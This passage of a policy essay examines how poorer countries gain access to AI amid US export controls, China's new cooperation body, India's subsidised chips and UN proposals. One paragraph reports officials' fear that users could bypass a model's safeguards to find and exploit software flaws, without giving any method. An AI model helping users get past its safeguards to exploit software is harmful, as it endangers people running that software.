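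A selected group of companies gets government support but no contract, and a foreign buyer still has to pay. The department's aims are commercial, and the programme does not require buyers to regulate frontier models or admit inspectors. In effect, it mainly requires them to choose American suppliers, and a country that buys every layer from one group may find it expensive to switch later. A second route, which opened on 30 November, is more flexible because companies can assemble a group around a particular deal and supply only the layers it needs.

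*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". This criticism matters most for poor countries, where companies expect the least profit. American officials can introduce a health ministry to a supplier, but without subsidies or cheap loans, the ministry may be unable to afford what the supplier sells.

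Buyers also have to believe that the supply will continue, and in June 2026 the US government gave them reason to doubt it. On 12 June, Amodei's company, Anthropic, received an order concerning its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, wherever that person lived. The order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

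Officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen uncovered only minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but argued that the process should be transparent and based on technical facts.

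The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Foreign customers therefore could not have predicted the cut-off from earlier practice, and they had no procedure for contesting it beforehand.

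On 26 June the department allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

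Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had already called the cut-off "another wake-up call", as Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues that the US government treated allies as adversaries and undermined its own export drive. He counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 projects to build AI under national control. Many of those projects began before June, so the order can have caused only part of that spending.

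India asked the United States to assure it that access to American AI models would not be suddenly cut off. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington during a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that is building AI supply chains without China. He said India could not build public services on American models if there were "abrupt cutoffs" (ANI, 2026, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*). He told the South China Morning Post that US officials had mentioned that access, once provided, would not be cut off, and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

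This was a weak guarantee. Krishnan was describing an understanding from a conversation, and in ANI's account it applied to "trusted partners", a status that the United States can grant or remove. On 26 June, the day after he spoke, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for its own list of trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. India accepted the assurance but also started work on an alternative. In July, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Krishnan's ministry was developing its own means of testing critical software instead of waiting for Mythos.

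The order's defenders can reasonably argue that a bargain meant to prevent catastrophes needs some way to withdraw a dangerous model, and O'Keefe and Amodei would give governments such powers. The outage was short, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so the damage was far smaller than the permanent loss in the earlier worked example. But foreign users lost access even though nobody had accused them of breaking a promise. A recipient that complied fully with an AI bargain would face the same risk unless the agreement specified when a supplier could suspend a model and who would review the decision.

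### What China offers and what it can supply

Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. A large part of the appeal of Chinese AI is that an American order of this kind cannot switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. After the June order, some Indians called for India to switch to open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Others proposed a national fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion.

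The Chinese government adds training, infrastructure and a role in writing the rules, as Chen (2026) describes in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, which are on poor terms with Washington or close to Moscow. But Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon also signed, and BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* lists South Africa among the signatories. Several of these governments have worked hard to stay on good terms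 with both the United States and China.

WAICO appears to ask very little of its members. The official summary, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), commits the organisation to cooperation, shared benefits and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no limits on the models members may train, no inspections and no duty to avoid American technology. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research and the reduction of inequalities among the organisation's aims. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organisation some standing beyond countries friendly to China. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", in a speech quoted by the Chinese state agency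 Xinhua in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The signatures suggest that many governments want a voice in an AI organisation when joining requires no visible sacrifice. They are poor evidence that developing countries would accept limits on AI in return for technology. At the Shanghai conference that followed, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first needed a chance to take part in the AI economy. A supplier that demanded early regulation would have to offer enough to win over governments that share his view.

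China's concrete promises are modest too. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight a year per country if about 130 countries share them equally. This could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not be enough to staff a national industry.

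Hardware is a greater weakness for China. Since 2022, American export controls have kept it from buying the best AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year and would deliver most of them inside China. He had an interest in presenting the controls as effective, and Chinese output has probably grown since. Still, Humain alone planned to buy three times Kessler's figure from Nvidia. As long as Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, Beijing will find it hard to supply many to other countries.

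Washington has also discouraged other countries from using the chips China can spare. On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister said her country would install 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation. A government that also wants Nvidia chips may therefore face American conditions on accepting a Chinese offer, even if Beijing sets none.

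A country that turned to China would become dependent on it too. Chinese developers could stop publishing new models, and a country whose engineers had trained on Chinese systems would find it hard to switch. A data centre built by Huawei would need Huawei's parts and repairs. Beijing has also shown that it will use its control of a scarce export. In 2025 it restricted sales of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A country can reduce its exposure to both powers by running Chinese open-weight models on American chips that it already owns. It would still need the United States for its next chips and, unless other developers caught up, China for its next free model.

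## How scholars, India, African governments and UN bodies have responded

Complaints about dependence on foreign technology predate the contest between American and Chinese AI. In 2019 Michael Kwet, a sociologist who had studied computers in South African schools, described the dominance of American technology companies as "digital colonialism". His main concern was ownership, because companies that own the software, hardware and networks can collect the profits and watch the users. In *The Costs of Connection*, published the same year, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compared the capture of people's daily lives as data to the colonial seizure of land. They thought this data capture happened in rich countries too.

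Others applied the argument to AI. Abeba Birhane, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), argued that imported systems carry Western assumptions and hold back African products. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, extended the criticism to the low-paid labelling of training data and the testing of risky systems on people with little legal protection.

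Recent critics have turned from data to chips. They use the term *compute colonialism* for a relation in which poorer countries supply data, labour, energy or markets while others own and control the computing power. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) borrows the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that whoever runs a hub in a global network can watch its users and cut them off, and counts Nvidia, TSMC and the three big American cloud companies as such hubs. In a July 2026 statement, published as the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two campaign coalitions made the broader charge that AI has strengthened the "neocolonial structures of development".

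### Four complaints about dependence

These critics make several independent claims. One is that a supplier can revoke access. Zeeshan Ahmad applies this claim directly to the AI bargain in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay for Pakistan's Express Tribune. He writes that American nuclear expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". He cites the Symington and Pressler amendments, US laws that restricted aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear programme. After the Pressler amendment cut off aid in 1990, the United States withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for.

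Ahmad misdates Eisenhower's speech to April 1953 and treats American oversight as part of the original offer, although Eisenhower set no such condition. The larger problem with his example is that Pakistan was building a bomb, so Washington could say it was enforcing a known condition. His comparison with the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is stronger because Washington could not say that in that case.

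Another complaint is that recipients have little influence over the rules. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that technical standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, while everyone else pays to adapt. Schoemaker, who works at the UN's own university and so has some interest in a larger role for the UN, also observes that groups such as China's new AI organisation choose their own members, and that a state with nothing to trade can only wait to be admitted. A recipient that only wanted a translation tool could accept having little influence, but it matters much more under a bargain in which the supplier uses its own tests to decide which models a country may use.

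The claim that value flows out of poor countries is harder to assess. The clearest cases are in data labelling. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Payments for cloud computing appear small. According to *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 World Bank report, lower-middle-income countries bought about 2 per cent of American cloud exports in 2023, or some $170 million, and low-income countries bought almost none. These figures probably miss sales through local subsidiaries. Still, being unable to buy cloud services seems to hurt the poorest countries more than large payments to foreign providers do.

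Critics also say that restraint would let the leading countries keep their lead while latecomers promised not to catch up. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on these grounds. Whether the objection applies to AI depends on who accepts the limits. A cap on the largest training runs would at present bind mainly American and Chinese companies, and could even slow the leaders if it applied to every country. If the leaders exempted themselves, the objection would be very hard to answer. The campaign coalitions want AI cooperation to follow a principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those most responsible for a problem do more. This would put most of the restraint on the suppliers of AI.

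### The case for renting

Development economists mainly reply that poor countries may do better renting computing power than building their own data centres. Renting avoids the initial cost of a data centre, lets users pay only for what they need, and leaves someone else to replace outdated machines. The World Bank put the price of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000 and the cost of a large AI data centre in the billions. It warns that without steady electricity, trained staff and enough local customers, a country could end up with "costly, underused infrastructure".

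Buying chips also leaves governments with less money for other things. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* stresses that many governments are already heavily in debt and have little room for expensive industrial policy. It recommends improving governance and the conditions for businesses to use AI.

Cheap electricity gives a country only a small cost advantage in supplying computing power. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the cost of supply in 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has only 5 megawatts of capacity. High financing costs can easily outweigh the savings from cheap power. If a local operator's cost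 of capital is ten percentage points above that of a large Western company, each hour of chip time costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

Lokshin asked whether poor countries could export computing power, not whether they should own some for their hospitals and ministries. A government might reasonably pay extra for machines that nobody abroad can switch off. The World Bank itself recognises that a country which keeps data in foreign data centres exposes its citizens and institutions to foreign laws and possible surveillance. Renting is also expensive. The Bank cites an Amazon price of $98 an hour for a virtual machine running on Nvidia's H100 chip, or more than $70,000 for a month of continuous use.

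The two camps are closer on policy than they sound. Ereli advises countries to give up on complete self-sufficiency and build smaller centres that run models rather than train them. Fabro Steibel, who heads a Brazilian technology institute, has proposed a "Gavi for AI", in which countries would pool their money to buy computing power as the Gavi alliance does for vaccines. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he said that Brazil, which by his figures has 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power, needed access to computing power but not necessarily its own capacity. A joint buyer could bargain for better prices and perhaps for notice before a supplier cut it off, but it would still need someone willing to sell.

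### India's chips and its choice of partners

India has chosen to own part of the AI computing capacity it uses. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time). Private companies bid to supply time on AI chips, and the government subsidises that time for startups and researchers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round of bidding covered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the total had passed 38,000 and users paid about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) per chip per hour. The lowest bids averaged nearly 115 rupees over the first three rounds, so the state appears to cover around two-fifths of the price.

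India has had difficulty finding users for its computing time. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in the country, and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world. The government plans to buy five years of time in advance on the next 10,000 chips. An August report, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), put the time approved for the 237 projects at 9.3 million chip-hours, enough to keep 38,000 chips busy for about ten days. That total may leave out the 20 Indian model developers that the mission also supports, so actual use is probably higher.

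Two weeks after the official's complaint, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be right if those companies need newer chips or larger clusters than the public programme offers. Either way, India's experience supports the World Bank's warning about underused machines. If a country with India's market and engineers has trouble matching chips to users, a small country would probably find it harder. Sahdev argues that India is subsidising the wrong thing, because chips lose their value within years, and should spend more of the money on data in its many languages.

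The programme lets India control prices and who uses the chips it has. But India still depends on American suppliers, since the successful bidders are buying from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. It therefore has a strong interest in good relations with Washington, even while it pays for an alternative.

India presented itself as an advocate of wider access to AI at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026. The preamble of the summit's New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), links AI's promise to sharing its benefits with all of humanity. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes an accompanying Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for affordable access to basic AI resources. According to News On AIR (2026), India's public broadcaster, the signatories have only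 "taken note of" the charter. They promised no specific quantity of chips or money, and recipients did not have to accept limits on their AI to qualify.

On the last day of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Under the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, and they support cooperation in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Members could come to accept limits on who receives the technology, similar to those the United Arab Emirates accepted, and the emphasis on trusted partners suggests alignment with the United States. The declaration does not limit the models a member may train or provide for inspections.

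A separate US-India statement went further in the opposite direction from O'Keefe's proposal. India and the United States rejected the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulations around growth and private enterprise, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. India was therefore not trading safety regulation for American technology, and if anything the United States was asking for lighter regulation. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

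American officials have adopted some of the critics' language. At the February signing, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, said "no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He had China in mind. But he said in a speech published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default", which would leave other countries dependent on the United States.

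Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, expects India to keep hedging. He thinks India might exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, but for its own reasons and "not at the behest of Washington". He also wrote in March that the United States should assure buyers it would not arbitrarily withdraw its technology. India asked for that assurance three months later, after the June suspension. India's membership of Pax Silica suggests it will accept a loose political alignment that requires little of it and that it can leave. It has not had to decide whether to accept limits on its own models.

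### African governments want their own capacity

African governments start with much less computing capacity, and buying more is harder for them. Sub-Saharan Africa has 16 per cent of the world's people but about 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity and none of its 500 fastest supercomputers, by the World Bank's count. According to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, a single AI chip costs the equivalent of 75 per cent of annual economic output per person in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal.

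The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, presents AI mainly as a tool for development in areas such as farming, health and education. It encourages member states to build skills, datasets and computing capacity, and to adopt laws that protect people from harmful uses. African governments are thus willing to regulate AI, but they propose to do so under their own laws and for their own citizens' benefit, and the strategy does not present regulation as a condition for getting foreign chips.

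At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, about fifty African countries backed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. The $60 billion was a target, and the declaration did not specify how much each government would contribute.

Later offers have been much smaller. In June 2025 a Canadian official announced $10 million from Canadian and British public bodies for a computing network, according to Digital Watch. Even if all of it went to Africa, it would be one six-thousandth of the Kigali target. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised a more substantial $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, but an African government that used Emirati data centres might be indirectly subject to the American conditions on the UAE's chips.

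Private investment is more likely to deliver computers soon. Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced plans in March 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, and 12,000 across five African countries within several years. Investors will put chips where they expect paying customers, so smaller economies may have to share. The World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025) recommends cross-border data centres and pooled computing power. Sharing would spread the cost and leave fewer machines idle, but countries without a data centre would depend on neighbours that had one.

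The best evidence of how African governments respond to foreign conditions comes from health aid. In late 2025 the United States began offering aid agreements that required recipients to share health data or samples. Kenya signed one in December, but its High Court soon suspended the transfer of personal health data. Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on a deal worth more than $300 million in February 2026. Its government spokesman objected that it would hand over data and samples without any guarantee of access to the resulting medicines. Since the two governments responded differently to similar offers, there is little reason to expect a single African answer to an AI bargain. Zimbabwe's objection also suggests that a guaranteed share of the results might have made the deal more acceptable.

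### The UN offers access without conditions

The UN is the only one of these forums that every developing country has a right to join. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, examined seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven countries took part in all of them.

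The advisory body proposed a global fund for AI and a network of centres that would provide training, computing power and data. It did not make a country's access depend on promises to limit AI. It also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and verify, like the IAEA, but did not recommend one yet. It thought such an agency might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

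Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus the same month. They agreed to establish a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries. The Compact also commits governments to the general aim of promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but countries that do little to meet it don't lose any help.

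Guterres has also kept access and restraint separate. In September 2025 he called at the Security Council for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for "equitable access to AI tools, computing power, and training" (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). He did not offer access in return for accepting the ban. At the same meeting Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, said that agreements on AI would need technical means of verification because countries may not trust one another. He too listed sharing AI's benefits as a goal in itself rather than a reward for restraint.

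The UN's approach is to provide access to AI without the kind of renunciation and inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Developing countries would give up nothing, which explains much of the approach's appeal to them and also why the suppliers have promised so little. The proposed fund would raise $3 billion from voluntary contributions. Divided equally among 130 countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough for roughly 600 to 770 Blackwell chips at the World Bank's prices, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The capacity network has made more progress, and Schoemaker reports that more than twenty countries have nominated centres.

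The first Global Dialogue met in July 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said that the next divide would "increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". By this standard, even a reliable subscription to a foreign model would not be enough. The campaign coalitions asked the Dialogue for more, including publicly owned computing power on a global scale and an end to what they call AI "extractivism". The bloc's statement does not show that its governments share these demands.

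Governments will review the Compact in 2027. Schoemaker fears the review will only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. He would prefer it to also examine groups such as Pax Silica and China's organisation, so that countries outside them could comment on their terms. He recommends paying for poorer delegations to attend and for experts to advise them. He also suggests that governments review one another's digital policies, as they already do with human rights. These reviews would be far weaker than nuclear inspections, but they would cover suppliers as well as recipients. The president of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who will run the 2027 review. The decision on its scope may come before the next secretary-general takes office on 1 January 2027.
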